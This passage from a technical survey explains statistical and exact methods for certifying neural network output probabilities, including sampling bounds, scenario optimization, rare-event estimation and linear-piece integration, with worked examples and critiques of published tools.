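The Dvoretzky-Kiefer-Wolfowitz (DKW) inequality removes this problem. Let F(t) be the probability that y ≤ t, and let F̂(t) be the share of sampled outputs with y ≤ t. The inequality bounds the largest gap between the two over all t:

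P(|F̂(t) − F(t)| > ε for some t) ≤ 2e^(−2Nε²).

Dvoretzky, Kiefer and Wolfowitz proved the DKW inequality in 1956 with an unspecified leading constant, and Massart showed in 1990 that the constant can be 2. The right-hand side is the same as Hoeffding's, so it requires the same number of samples. The 38,005 samples that estimate P(y ≤ 1.5) to within 0.01 also estimate P(y ≤ t) to within 0.01 for every other t. Budde and colleagues use the DKW inequality to bound several quantities at once, such as quantiles and averages over the tail of a distribution, without dividing β among them.

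The inequality applies to a single number per sample, so multiple network outputs must first be combined into one number. Blohm (2025), in *Probabilistic Verification of Black Box Systems*, uses a more general method, with a sample large enough to give guarantees for every specification in a chosen class.

### When no sample fails

Safety requirements usually ask for a violation probability below some small Δ, and there is a much cheaper test for this than estimating p. Draw N inputs and accept the network only if every output lands in the target set. If the violation probability is above Δ, each draw succeeds with probability below 1 − Δ, so all N succeed with probability below (1 − Δ)^N. The test therefore accepts a bad network with probability at most β if

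(1 − Δ)^N ≤ β, or N ≥ ln(1/β)/ln(1/(1 − Δ)).

For small Δ, the required number of samples is close to ln(1/β)/Δ. With Δ = β = 0.001, it is 6,905, while Hoeffding's inequality with ε = 0.001 requires 3,800,452. Hoeffding requires more because its sample count grows as 1/ε², while the count here grows as 1/Δ.

The drawback is that the test rejects many networks that meet the requirement. A network with a violation probability of 0.0001, a tenth of the allowed limit, succeeds on all 6,905 samples only about half the time. At 0.0005, which is still within the limit, it passes about 3% of the time. A rejection therefore doesn't show that the network fails the requirement.

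Allowing a few failures helps. If the test accepts up to m failures, with m chosen in advance, it accepts a bad network with probability at most

B(N, Δ, m) = the sum over i = 0, …, m of C(N, i) Δⁱ(1 − Δ)^(N−i),

where C(N, i) is the number of ways to choose i of the N samples. Alamo, Tempo and colleagues (2013), in *Randomized Methods for Design of Uncertain Systems*, prove that this is at most β whenever

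N ≥ (m + ln(1/β) + √(2m ln(1/β)))/Δ.

For m = 5 allowed violations and Δ = β = 0.001, the formula gives 20,220 samples, and solving B(N, Δ, m) ≤ β numerically gives about 16,450. The smaller number is still 2.4 times what a test allowing no violations needs, but with it the network with violation probability 0.0001 passes about 99% of the time.

Other verifiers also use the rule for zero failures. *Probabilistically Tightened Linear Relaxation-based Perturbation Analysis for Neural Network Verification* (2025) applies it in linear bound propagation, replacing the proven ranges of the preactivations with sampled ones. The sampled ranges are narrower, so the final bounds are tighter, but these bounds hold only for a chosen fraction of the inputs and with a chosen confidence. *BaB-prob* (2025), a branch-and-bound method, estimates the probability of each branch from 100,000 samples, so its bounds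 also depend on a confidence level.

### The scenario bound

Scenario optimization finds the best values of some variables that satisfy a constraint for every sampled input, then bounds the probability that a new input violates the constraint. In the simplest version for verification, the only variable is the amount θ by which the target set must grow to contain all N sampled outputs.

For convex problems with n variables, Alamo and colleagues give the condition B(N, Δ, n − 1) ≤ β. With one variable this becomes (1 − Δ)^N ≤ β, the same rule as before, even though the data now determine the set. To see why, let q be the enlargement that leaves exactly a fraction Δ of the probability outside. The sampled θ is too small only if it is below q, which requires all N outputs to lie inside the set enlarged by q. This happens with probability (1 − Δ)^N.

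Many papers use a simpler formula that gives a larger N. Sivaramakrishnan and colleagues use

N ≥ (1/Δ)(e/(e − 1))(ln(1/β) + n).

Alamo and colleagues give the corresponding formula with n − 1 in place of n. Both formulas are valid, but for one variable they produce a larger sample size than necessary.

| Rule | Samples for Δ = β = ε = 0.001 | What it certifies with 99.9% confidence |
|---|---|---|
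| Hoeffding | 3,800,452 | The estimate for one fixed target set is within 0.001 of p |
| DKW | 3,800,452 | The same for every threshold at once |
| Scenario formula in SAVER | 12,510 | The set enlarged to hold all samples has p ≥ 0.999 |
| Scenario formula of Alamo and colleagues | 10,928 | The same |
| Exact binomial rule | 6,905 | The same, and p ≥ 0.999 for a fixed set if no sample fails |

### SAVER and the Cauchy example

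SAVER, the toolbox of Sivaramakrishnan and colleagues, offers both DKW and scenario optimization. It describes the target set by a signed distance function, which is the distance to the set for an output outside it and minus the distance to the boundary for an output inside. For the small network's target y ≤ 1.5, the signed distance is y − 1.5. The signed distance reduces an output of any dimension to one number, so DKW can be applied. An output is in the target set if its signed distance is at most 0. Raising this limit to θ enlarges the set by θ in every direction, while a negative θ shrinks it.

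Both algorithms draw N inputs, run the network on them and compute N signed distances. The DKW version finds the share of these distances that are at most 0. To resize the set, it chooses θ so that a share 1 − Δ of the distances are at most θ. The scenario version takes the largest signed distance as θ. If θ is 0 or less, the original set passes.

The first example is a ReLU network with four inputs, two layers of ten units and two outputs. The inputs follow the heavy-tailed standard Cauchy distribution. The target set is a disc of radius 20,000 around the origin, and the required probability of the output landing in it is 0.999. DKW, with 3,800,452 samples, returned θ = −19,232.62, which shrinks the radius to about 767. The scenario version, with 12,510 samples, returned θ = −3,779.28, which shrinks it to about 16,221.

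The two radii differ by a factor of 21 because they measure different quantities. The smaller one is the empirical 0.999 quantile, so 99.9% of the sampled outputs lie within it. Since the true share may be lower by ε = 0.001, DKW certifies a satisfaction probability of only 0.998 for this disc. To certify 0.999, the algorithm would have to use the empirical quantile at level 0.999 + ε = 1, so the disc would have to contain all 3.8 million sampled outputs.

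The most extreme of 12,510 outputs sets the larger radius. Far from the origin, doubling the radius roughly halves the probability of landing outside, as is typical of Cauchy tails. If 1 in 1,000 outputs lies beyond 767, then about 1 in 21,000 lies beyond 16,221. The scenario disc is therefore valid but much larger than necessary to meet a requirement of 0.999. By the same estimate, about 150 of the 3.8 million outputs lie outside the original radius of 20,000, so DKW would certify slightly less than 0.999 for the original disc too, although Sivaramakrishnan and colleagues report that it passes.

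The binomial rule with m failures gives a smaller set from the same data by replacing the largest signed distance with the one that leaves exactly m samples outside. By the argument used for the scenario bound, the resulting set has a satisfaction probability of at least 1 − Δ with confidence 1 − β if B(N, Δ, m) ≤ β. For the full 0.999 guarantee, m can be about 3,610 with 3,800,452 samples, and the disc's radius would be roughly 810. With 100,000 samples and the same guarantee, m can be about 70, and the radius would be roughly 1,100.

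The other two SAVER examples show how widely sampling applies. In one, an aircraft taxis 100 metres down a runway in a simulator, steered by a controller that uses a network's output on noisy camera images. The requirement was to finish within 1 metre of the centreline with probability 0.9. The 381 simulated runs took two hours. DKW enlarged the limit to 1.9 metres, and the scenario version enlarged it to 2.25 metres. Because ε was 0.1, the 1.9-metre limit has a certified probability of only 0.8.

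The remaining example adds noise to an image of the digit 7 and requires a classifier to still classify it as a 7 with probability 0.99. SAVER reported a failure, but this is hard to interpret because the printed inequalities require the score for 7 to be no higher than any other score, the reverse of the intended condition. Either the paper has a misprint or the test checked the wrong set.

### Certificates from the smallest margin

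Anderson and Sojoudi (2020), in *Certifying Neural Network Robustness to Random Input Noise from Samples*, applied the scenario approach to image classifiers. They define the margin as the score of the correct class minus the score of one chosen rival, so a negative margin means that the rival wins. The method draws N noisy versions of an image and finds the smallest margin. If it is not negative, the probability of losing to that rival is at most Δ with confidence 1 − β, provided that

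N ≥ (2/Δ)(ln(1/β) + 1).

This test also accepts no failures, but its formula for the sample size is looser. For Δ = β = 0.001, the formula gives 15,816 samples, more than twice the 6,905 needed.

They then searched for the largest noise level that passes, drawing new samples at each step. On ReLU classifiers of handwritten digits, the certified noise radius was about 7 to 44 times as large as the one from PROVEN, a method that computes probability bounds from linear bounds on the network. The advantage grew with network size, which fits their explanation that linear bounds become looser in larger networks. For linear classifiers, where those bounds are exact, the two methods gave much closer results.

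The comparison favours sampling partly because the guarantees differ. Each sampling certificate can be wrong with probability β = 10⁻⁵, while PROVEN's bounds have no such failure probability. The search also runs several tests and keeps the largest radius that passes. If it runs ten tests, the chance that at least one wrongly passes is up to 10⁻⁴. This is still small, and a larger sample could bring it back to 10⁻⁵.

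In a companion paper, *Data-Driven Assessment of Deep Neural Networks with Random Input Uncertainty* (2020), Anderson and Sojoudi also estimate where the outputs lie by fitting a set with several adjustable parameters. The 1 in the formula becomes the number of parameters. For a ReLU network with five inputs and two outputs, an ellipse with three parameters needed 291 samples at Δ = 0.1 and β = 10⁻⁵, and lay entirely inside the safe set. However, they took the ellipse's proportions from the same 291 outputs, and their theorem assumes that the family of sets is fixed beforehand. Fitting the proportions on a separate sample would avoid this problem.

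### Stopping early

A fixed sample size wastes computation when the first few samples already make the answer clear. If the limit on violations is 10% and 30 of the first 100 outputs fail, there is little reason to draw millions more. But the formulas above don't hold if sampling stops as soon as the result looks convincing, because each check of the data is another chance to draw the wrong conclusion.

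*Scalable Quantitative Verification For Deep Neural Networks* (Baluta, Chua and colleagues, 2020) presents PROVERO, a tool that limits in advance how many times it checks the samples and divides the allowed error probability β among those checks. It answers "yes" if the violation probability is at most Δ and "no" if it is above Δ + η, each with confidence 1 − β. Between Δ and Δ + η, either answer is acceptable.

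Its basic step is a test that separates two levels a < b with

N = (√(3a) + √(2b))² ln(1/β)/(b − a)²

samples. Levels that are far apart are cheap to separate. At 99% confidence, telling 0.05 from 0.1 takes 1,283 samples, while telling 0.1 from 0.101 takes about 4.6 million. PROVERO therefore begins with wide intervals on either side of the limit. If a test below the limit shows that the violation probability is under Δ, it stops with "yes". If a test above the limit shows that the probability is over Δ + η, it stops with "no". Otherwise it halves the intervals and tries again. The most expensive test, between Δ and Δ + η, comes last.

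For Δ = 0.1, η = 0.001, β = 0.01 and a true violation probability of 0.3, Baluta and colleagues report that PROVERO needs 4,246 samples, compared with over 55 million for direct estimation. But their baseline uses unusually many samples, since Hoeffding's inequality would need only about 10.6 million for the same task. On their benchmarks, PROVERO used 27 to 687 times fewer samples than the baseline, or about 5 to 130 times fewer than Hoeffding's inequality would require.

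The "no" answers are less reliable than the paper claims when Δ is small. The proof uses a Chernoff bound that holds only for deviations no larger than the probability itself, but PROVERO's wide intervals involve larger deviations. With Δ = η = 0.001 and β = 0.01, its first test above the limit draws about 16 inputs and returns "no" if any of them fails. A network with a violation probability of exactly 0.001 fails at least once in 16 draws about 1.6% of the time, more than the guaranteed maximum of 1%. The "yes" answers rely on a different, valid bound, so certificates of a low violation probability are not affected.

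Baluta and colleagues tested PROVERO on 38 image classifiers, five of which had 15 to 50 million hidden units. It gave a definite answer in at least 95% of cases, within 600 seconds per image on the smaller networks and 2,000 on the larger ones. The deterministic verifier ERAN timed out on all five large networks. On the smaller ones, it was inconclusive for more than half of the inputs when pixels could change by more than 0.05. However, PROVERO can answer "yes" even if a small share of the possible inputs are counterexamples, which a "yes" from ERAN rules out.

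Newer methods let the user stop after any number of samples, without planning in advance when to check the results. *Sim-to-Real Betting on the E-Process* (2026) describes the idea as a bet against a hypothesis. To test whether the violation probability is at least Δ, the user starts with one unit of money and bets on each run that the output will stay in the target set. The bet is fair if the violation probability is exactly Δ and unfavourable if it is higher. If the hypothesis is true, the chance of ever reaching 1/β units is therefore at most β, by Ville's inequality. If the money reaches 1/β, the user can stop and reject the hypothesis, which certifies with confidence 1 − β that the violation probability is below Δ.

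Betting everything on each run multiplies the money by 1/(1 − Δ) after a success and reduces it to zero after a failure. The money reaches 1/β after N successes if (1 − Δ)^N ≤ β, so this strategy is the same as the rule for zero failures, which needs 6,905 samples when Δ = β = 0.001. Betting about half each time is safer, but for the same Δ and β it takes 13,819 samples if nothing fails, and each failure adds about 1,385. The guarantee holds for any betting strategy that uses only past results, so the user can adjust the bets between runs. Trakas, Mirzaeedodangeh and Lindemann (2026) apply this kind of test to controllers in *Anytime-Valid Certification of Robustness Margins for Safe Control via E-Values*.

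### What a sample proves

No number of successful runs can show that every input is safe, so the common objection to sampling, that the next input might fail, is correct for the deterministic question. A random sample can easily miss a small region of violations, but an attacker who searches for violations may find it.

Sampling can give a statistical guarantee about the probability that a network's output stays in the target set. If 6,905 sampled inputs all produce outputs in the set, then either that probability is at least 0.999 or an event with probability at most 0.001 has occurred. This guarantee needs no assumption about the network, but the samples must be independent and come from the distribution of inputs the network will receive.

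The 99.9% confidence level limits how often a network that violates the requirement passes the test. The probability that a network that passed meets the requirement also depends on which networks are tested, so it may not be 99.9%. Suppose a company tests only networks with a violation probability of 0.0011, just over the limit. Each has about a 1 in 2,000 chance of passing, and every network that passes is a false acceptance.

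Lowering β, the risk of an unlucky draw, from 0.001 to one in a billion only triples the sample, to 20,713 runs. At that level, a false guarantee is more likely to come from a programming error than from an unlucky draw. Deterministic verifiers have programming errors too, as the incorrect answers in the 2026 competition show. Lowering Δ, the bound on the violation probability, to one in a billion takes far more runs, about 6.9 billion without a single failure, even at β = 0.001.

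## Failures too rare for ordinary sampling

Certifying with 95% confidence that the violation probability is below p takes about 3/p random samples with no failures, because ln(1/0.05) is about 3. For p = 10⁻⁹, that is about 3 billion samples.

Estimating a small failure probability p takes even more samples. With N samples, the relative error of a plain estimate (its standard deviation divided by p) is √((1 − p)/(Np)), or about 1/√(Np). An error of 10% requires N = 100/p, which is also the rule of thumb in *High-dimensional reliability-oriented Shapley effects estimation* (2026). For p = 10⁻⁹, that is 100 billion samples. In *A Statistical Approach to Assessing Neural Network Robustness* (2018), Webb, Rainforth and colleagues needed about an hour for 5 million runs of an image classifier with 2 million parameters. At that speed, 3 billion runs would take 25 days and 100 billion would take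 more than two years.

Rare-event methods need far fewer runs than plain sampling because they concentrate runs near the violations, but they lack plain sampling's main advantage, a guarantee that needs no assumption about the network.

### Multilevel splitting

Adaptive multilevel splitting writes a small probability as a product of larger ones. The basic idea dates from 1951, and engineers also call the adaptive version subset simulation, as *Fluctuation Analysis of Adaptive Multilevel Splitting* (2014) notes. Webb and colleagues applied it to neural networks. They use a score s(x) that is at least 0 exactly when the output violates the requirement. For a classifier, this is the highest score of any wrong class minus the score of the correct class. For levels L₁ < L₂ < … < L_K = 0,

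P(s ≥ 0) = P(s ≥ L₁) × P(s ≥ L₂ given s ≥ L₁) × … × P(s ≥ 0 given s ≥ L_{K−1}).

The algorithm keeps a population of N inputs, called particles, and chooses the levels as it runs:

1. Draw N particles from the input distribution and compute their scores.
2. Set the next level so that the top tenth of the particles reach it, or to 0 if that level would be above 0. The share of particles that reach the level estimates the next factor.
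3. Discard the particles below the level and copy randomly chosen survivors until there are N again.
4. Move each particle by M small random steps, rejecting any step that falls below the level. (For non-uniform inputs, the algorithm also rejects some steps towards less likely inputs.)
5. Return to step 2 until the level reaches 0, then multiply the factors.

If no violation exists, the level never reaches 0. Webb and colleagues therefore stop and return 0 when the running product falls below a chosen minimum.

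For the small network with the target y ≤ 1.999, the violation probability is 0.00025. The ideal levels for y are about 1.634, 1.960, 1.996 and 1.999. The first three factors are 0.1 and the last is 0.25, so their product is 0.00025.

For a probability of 10⁻⁹, the algorithm multiplies nine factors of 0.1. With N = 10,000, each factor has a relative error of 3%, and their product has an error of 9% if the particles at each level are independent. Making them nearly independent takes most of the computation. With M = 1,000, the nine levels take about 90 million runs, while plain sampling would need over 100 billion for the same accuracy.

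The method gives no confidence level for a fixed N. The estimate is unbiased if the particles at each level are perfect samples and the score has a continuous distribution. But moved copies stay correlated with the particles they came from, and a ReLU network can give the same score over a whole region, as the small network does on its left triangle. When the estimate is positive, the method has found actual inputs whose outputs leave the target set, and anyone can check them by running the network.

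Webb and colleagues tested the method on 500 properties of a small collision-detection network, 172 of which have counterexamples. Splitting found a violation for all 172 and took 3 seconds per property. Plain sampling with 10 billion inputs missed eight of them and took about 3 minutes per property. Both methods returned zero for the other 328 properties, but this is not evidence of accuracy because those properties have no violations to find. On the classifier with 2 million parameters, splitting took 5 to 15 minutes per estimate and agreed with plain sampling where violations were common enough to compare the two.

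### Fewer particles and better moves

Tit, Furon and Rousset (2021) turned splitting into a yes-or-no test in *Efficient Statistical Assessment of Neural Network Corruption Robustness*. In each round, the algorithm discards only the lowest-scoring particle and replaces it with a copy of another particle, which it then moves. With two particles, a typical round multiplies the remaining probability by about 0.6. If the lowest score is still below 0 after m rounds, the test certifies that the violation probability is below the chosen limit.

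For a limit of 10⁻¹⁰ and 99% confidence, m is 64. At 40 moves per round, this takes 2,560 runs, compared with the 46 billion that would be needed under the rule for zero failures. The number of runs grows with the logarithm of 1/p rather than with 1/p. On two ImageNet classifiers, the test averaged 1,037 to 1,537 runs per image for a limit of 10⁻¹⁵.

The stated confidence is exact only if each replacement is an independent draw from all inputs above the current level. Tit and colleagues prove that replacements approach such draws as the number of moves grows, but 40 moves may be too few.

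*Gradient-Informed Neural Network Statistical Robustness Estimation* (Tit, Furon and Rousset, 2023) improves the moves by using the gradient of the score. It replaces the hard levels with a weight e^(−βV(x)), where V(x) is how far the score is below 0, or zero for a violation. All inputs have equal weight at β = 0, and as β grows, the weights of all inputs except violations fall toward 0. The algorithm raises β in steps, multiplies the average changes in weight, and moves the particles by Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, which uses the gradient to make longer moves that are still likely to be accepted.

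On a classifier of handwritten digits, the gradient method reached the reference value with 10 moves per step, while the older splitting method of Webb and colleagues needed at least 500. With fewer moves, the older method's estimates were much too low. On ResNet18, an ImageNet classifier with 11 million parameters, the older method returned zero even with many particles and moves. However, the reference value for the digits came from a long run of the gradient method, so the comparison could not reveal violations that both methods miss.

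The gradient-based estimate is unbiased, and it is consistent, meaning it approaches the true probability as the number of particles grows. Neither property guarantees that a single run is accurate. Most runs can underestimate the probability as long as a few overestimate it by enough to correct the average.

### Importance sampling

Importance sampling draws inputs from a different distribution that produces more violations, then corrects for the change. If the original density is f and the new one is g, each violation at x counts as f(x)/g(x) instead of 1. The average over all samples is an unbiased estimate of the violation probability p as long as g is positive wherever violations can occur.

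Suppose x is a standard Gaussian input and a violation means x ≥ 5, which has probability 2.9 × 10⁻⁷. If we instead draw x from a Gaussian with mean 5, half the samples are violations, each with weight e^(12.5 − 5x). Estimating the probability with an error of 10% then takes about 570 samples, compared with 350 million for plain sampling.

For a network, it is hard to know where to centre the new distribution. With Gaussian inputs, a good choice is the most likely violating input, and an adversarial attack can search for it. Tit and Furon (2024) use attacks this way in *Fast Reliability Estimation for Neural Networks with Adversarial Attack-Driven Importance Sampling* and report accurate estimates on classifiers of digits and small colour images. They acknowledge that the method depends on the attack succeeding and cannot handle inputs as large as ImageNet images.

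The usual error bar for importance sampling comes from the spread of the observed weights. It is only asymptotically valid, and for a fixed number of samples it can be badly wrong if the sample misses large weights.

### A failure region that the search never enters

The following network has one standard Gaussian input and two hidden units:

y = ReLU(x) + 50 ReLU(−x − 4.4).

The output must stay below 5. Violations occur for x ≥ 5, with probability 2.9 × 10⁻⁷, and for x ≤ −4.5, with probability 3.4 × 10⁻⁶. The left region therefore accounts for 92% of the total violation probability of 3.7 × 10⁻⁶. But the output is constantly 0 between −4.4 and 0, so nothing there indicates that violations lie further left.

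A gradient attack that starts at a positive x moves right and finds x = 5. If it starts between −4.4 and 0, the gradient is zero and it doesn't move. Importance sampling centred at 5 then gives 2.9 × 10⁻⁷, which is 13 times too low, yet the error estimated from 570 samples is only 10%. The estimator is still unbiased, because about one draw in 10²¹ lands in the left region and has a weight of at least 10¹⁵, but no one will ever see such a draw in practice.

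Splitting usually fails here too. With 10,000 particles, the first level is about y = 1.28. Only about 5% of runs start with a particle far enough left to reach it. In the other 95%, every survivor is on the right, and crossing the gap would take a single step longer than 5.7. These runs also give an estimate of about 2.9 × 10⁻⁷, so repeating the algorithm a few times would probably make the wrong answer look reliable.

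In *Deep Probabilistic Accelerated Evaluation*, Arief, Huang and colleagues (2020) prove a general result of this kind for a Gaussian input with violations in both tails. If the sampling distribution covers only one tail, the estimate settles near that tail's probability, and the measured error looks acceptable. They warn that splitting has the same risk.

Real tests show signs of the same problem. Tit and colleagues ran their two-particle test on 225 ACAS Xu cases with a limit of 10⁻⁵⁰. It certified nine cases that the complete verifier ERAN did not, and made the same decisions in all ten repetitions. Tit and colleagues attribute these false certificates to a limit that was still too high, but it seems more likely that the particles missed larger regions of violations. For the limit to be the cause, the violations would need a total probability below 10⁻⁵⁰. With five inputs, a cube that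 small has sides of 10⁻¹⁰ of each input's range, which is finer than single-precision numbers can resolve.

One way to avoid such misses is to combine sampling with an exhaustive search, as Bai, Huang and colleagues (2020) do for ReLU networks with Gaussian inputs in *Rare-Event Simulation for Neural Network and Random Forest Predictors*. They find the most likely violating input by mixed-integer programming, with a binary variable for whether each ReLU is active. They exclude the half-space beyond that point and search again, until the remaining region contains no violations. They then sample from an equally weighted mixture of Gaussians, one centred at each point found.

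In the example, the search finds the point −4.5, then 5, and then no more. About 940 samples from the two-part mixture estimate the full failure probability, 3.7 × 10⁻⁶, to within 10%. The complete search also makes a confidence guarantee possible, because no weight can exceed 2e^(−4.5²/2), or about 0.00008. By Hoeffding's inequality, scaled to this range, 180,000 samples give an error of at most about 10% of p with 99.9% confidence.

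Bai and colleagues prove that, as the threshold for a violation rises, the number of samples needed for a given relative error grows polynomially, even though the probability of a violation shrinks exponentially. The search for violations is the hard step, because showing that none remain is the same NP-hard task that a deterministic verifier faces. The approach is therefore limited to networks on which complete verification is practical.

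### Tail bounds from a few thousand runs

Pautov, Tursynbek and colleagues (2021), in *CC-Cert*, avoid searching for violations and extrapolate from ordinary samples. They apply random changes to an image, such as rotations, and measure the largest change Z in any class probability. If d is half the gap between the top two class probabilities, the predicted class cannot change while Z < d. Markov's inequality then gives the Chernoff-Cramér bound:

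P(Z ≥ d) ≤ E[e^(tZ)]/e^(td), for any t > 0.

CC-Cert estimates the mean E[e^(tZ)] from 200 random changes and picks the t that gives the smallest bound. It repeats this 30 times, takes the largest of the 30 results and divides it by 0.9. With these 6,000 runs, it can certify a probability of 10⁻¹⁰, while the 3/p rule would require 30 billion runs.

CC-Cert's proof assumes that the standard deviation of e^(tZ) is about the same as its mean. Under this assumption, the chance that the estimated bound is below the true Chernoff-Cramér bound is less than one in a billion. But the samples cannot confirm the assumption, since rare large values of Z may contribute most of the mean. Suppose a random rotation changes the class with probability 1 in 100,000. Then there is a 94% chance that 6,000 sampled rotations include none that change the class, and CC-Cert may certify a failure probability of at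 most 10⁻¹⁰ for a network whose true failure probability is 10⁻⁵.

Large values of t make this problem worse, and the algorithm Pautov and colleagues describe allows t to be as large as 10,000. At that value, the bound falls below 10⁻¹⁰ whenever every sampled Z is at least 0.0024 below d. The procedure is then little more than a test with 6,000 samples and no failures, which supports a bound of about 0.0005 at 95% confidence.

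CC-Cert's certificates mostly look plausible in the experiments. For a digit classifier trained on rotated images, it certified 97.0% of 500 test images at the 10⁻¹⁰ level, and 98.0% kept the correct class under a grid of 20 rotations. But for combined changes of scale and brightness on a normally trained classifier, it certified 13.4% of images, while only 13.0% kept the correct class across the grid. At least two images were therefore certified even though the network misclassified them at some point on the grid. A coarse grid would be unlikely to include such a point if violations had probability below 10⁻¹⁰.

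### Work from 2024 to 2026

For ReLU classifiers, the main recent addition is the attack-driven importance sampling of Tit and Furon. Much of the other new work comes from structural engineering and concerns failures in several separate regions. *Safe cross-entropy-based importance sampling for rare event simulations* (2025) studies a method that adapts its sampling distribution over a sequence of increasingly rare events, and reports that the estimates become less stable when there are several failure regions. *Efficient rare event estimation for multimodal and high-dimensional system reliability* (2025) combines splitting with adaptive importance sampling for such problems, and *Repulsive normalizing flow mixtures for adaptive importance sampling* (2026) uses mixtures of learned distributions. These methods should be less likely to miss a failure region, but because they treat the system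 as a black box, they cannot rule out one that none of their runs has entered.

Splitting also needs a score that increases as an input gets closer to failure. Such a score is easy to define for a classifier but not for every system. *SCARCE* (2026) learns one from examples of failures. When the failure probability is small, the method's error comes mainly from harmless inputs that the learned score places close to failure.

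Researchers have also applied both approaches to language models, which are not plain ReLU networks. Wu and Hilton's *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (2024) found that, in small models, importance sampling was more accurate than extrapolating from a distribution fitted to the model's output scores, and both were better than plain sampling. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) reports that, for the rarest outputs, importance sampling over input text often finds no input that triggers them and so gives an estimate of zero. The paper instead uses adaptive multilevel splitting to estimate probabilities between 10⁻⁵ and 10⁻⁹.

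## Computing the output distribution exactly

Rare-event sampling can miss a failure region if none of its samples land in it. Exact methods avoid this by computing a probability for every linear piece of the network and adding the results. Their results need no confidence level, and the methods work the same way whether failures are common or one in a billion. But the number of pieces can be enormous, and with many inputs even the probability of a single piece is hard to compute.

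### A sum over linear pieces

Let C₁, C₂, … be the polyhedra on which the network is affine, with f(x) = Aⱼx + cⱼ on Cⱼ. Suppose the inequalities Gy ≤ g describe the target set T. On Cⱼ they become G(Aⱼx + cⱼ) ≤ g, which is a list of linear inequalities in x. The acceptable inputs in Cⱼ therefore form a smaller polyhedron. Different polyhedra meet only at their boundaries, which have probability zero if the input has a density, so

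P(f(X) lies in T) = the sum over j of P(X lies in Cⱼ and G(AⱼX + cⱼ) ≤ g).

The small network has four pieces. For the target y ≤ 1.5, they contribute:

| Part of the square | y ≤ 1.5 becomes | Acceptable area | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right triangle | x₁ ≤ 0.75 | 0.5625 | 9/64 |
| Top triangle | x₁ + x₂ ≤ 1.5 | 0.9375 | 15/64 |
| Bottom triangle | x₁ − x₂ ≤ 1.5 | 0.9375 | 15/64 |
| Left triangle | 0 ≤ 1.5, always true | 1 | 16/64 |

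The satisfaction probability is 55/64, or about 0.8594.

The same calculation with a general threshold t between 0 and 2 gives the output's whole cumulative distribution function, the probability F(t) that y ≤ t:

F(t) = 1/4 + t/2 − t²/16.

At t = 0 the function jumps from 0 to 1/4, because the output is 0 on the entire left triangle.

### ProbStars

Hoang-Dung Tran's group introduced ProbStars in 2023 and built them into StarV. A ProbStar is a star set whose coefficients α follow a Gaussian distribution. *ProbStar Temporal Logic for Verifying Temporal Properties of Learning-enabled Systems* (Tran, 2025) defines a ProbStar's probability as the probability that α satisfies the star's linear constraints.

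A ProbStar passes through the network just as an ordinary star does. The distribution of its coefficients α never changes, because they still describe the original input. StarV computes the Gaussian probability of the violating part of each output star. The stars come from separate parts of the input set, so the total probability of a violation is the sum of these probabilities.

As an example, suppose each input of the small network has a Gaussian distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 0.5, and the inputs are still constrained to the square. Three of the four output stars contain points that violate y ≤ 1.5, and the violating parts have probabilities of about 0.0401, 0.0025 and 0.0025, which add up to 0.045. Only 0.911 of the Gaussian's probability lies in the square, and StarV does not rescale its results to account for this.

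StarV can also save time by dropping intermediate stars whose probability is below a chosen threshold. The violations in the remaining stars give a lower bound on the violation probability. Adding the total probability of the dropped stars gives an upper bound, since all of them might have led to violations. The upper bound can be very loose. In an ACAS Xu example from Tran and colleagues, the exact value was 9.07 × 10⁻⁶, but dropping stars below 10⁻⁵ gave a range from 3.9 × 10⁻⁶ to 0.054. Because each dropped star had a probability below 10⁻⁵, at least 5,000 of them must have contributed to the upper bound.

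Tran also applies ProbStars to properties that extend over time, such as whether two cars ever come too close and stay that way for the next five steps. The inputs that satisfy such a property can form overlapping stars, so adding the stars' probabilities would count some inputs twice. Inclusion-exclusion corrects this by subtracting the probabilities of pairwise overlaps, adding back those of triple overlaps, and so on, which can take 2ⁿ − 1 terms for n stars.

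Tran's results for a cruise-control system show that narrow intervals are not always reliable. The probability that the cars have come too close within T steps cannot fall as T grows, but the reported interval is [0.01902, 0.01907] for T = 20 and only [0.0121, 0.0125] for T = 30. Unless the two runs differed in some other way, at least one interval is wrong.

### Polynomial densities

The areas in the small example were easy to compute because the input density was constant. Kofnov, Kapla and colleagues (2025), in *Exact Upper and Lower Bounds for the Output Distribution of Neural Networks*, extend the calculation to any density that is a polynomial on each of finitely many simplices. A simplex is the generalization of a triangle to n dimensions, with n + 1 corners. Their method has five steps:

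1. Find every polytope (bounded polyhedron) on which the network is affine.
2. Intersect each polytope with each simplex of the density, so that the network is affine and the density is a single polynomial on every resulting piece.
3. Cut each piece with the output condition f(x) ≤ t.
4. Divide what is left into simplices.
5. Integrate the polynomial over each simplex with an exact formula, and add the results.

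In the small network, the condition x₁ + x₂ ≤ 1.5 cuts a corner off the top triangle and leaves a quadrilateral with corners (0, 0), (0.75, 0.75), (0.5, 1) and (−1, 1). A line from (0, 0) to (0.5, 1) divides it into triangles with areas 0.1875 and 0.75, which add up to the 0.9375 in the table.

Now suppose that inputs further to the right are more likely, with density (1 + x₁)/4. The integral of a linear function over a triangle is the triangle's area times the function's value at the centroid. Applying this rule to every triangle gives a satisfaction probability of 71/96, or about 0.740. This is lower than before because the violating inputs lie on the right.

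Kofnov and colleagues tested the exact method on an iris flower classifier with two inputs and three hidden layers of 12 ReLUs. The inputs followed Beta distributions with parameters (2, 2) and (3, 2), whose densities are the polynomials 6x(1 − x) and 12x²(1 − x). The computed distribution function coincided with an estimate from 100,000 samples.

For other continuous densities on a box, the method bounds the density above and below by constants on each simplex. These constants give upper and lower bounds on the output's distribution function, and smaller simplices tighten those bounds. Gaussian inputs must be truncated first because the method needs a bounded region.

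A similar idea works for other activation functions that are continuous and never decrease, such as tanh. Where tanh curves upwards, line segments between points on its graph lie above it, and tangents lie below it. Where it curves downwards, the tangents lie above it and the segments below. Joining these lines gives piecewise linear upper and lower bounds on tanh, and a sum of ReLUs can compute each bound. In the next layer, the sign of each weight determines whether the method uses the upper or lower bound on the incoming unit, as in interval arithmetic.

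The result is a pair of ReLU networks, L and U, with L(x) ≤ f(x) ≤ U(x) for every x in the box. If U(x) ≤ t, then f(x) ≤ t, so P(U(X) ≤ t) is a lower bound on P(f(X) ≤ t). Similarly, P(L(X) ≤ t) is an upper bound. On a tanh version of the iris network, using ten segments for each curved section of tanh made the bounding networks nearly indistinguishable from the original. But this replaces each tanh unit with dozens of ReLUs, which can greatly increase the number of linear pieces.

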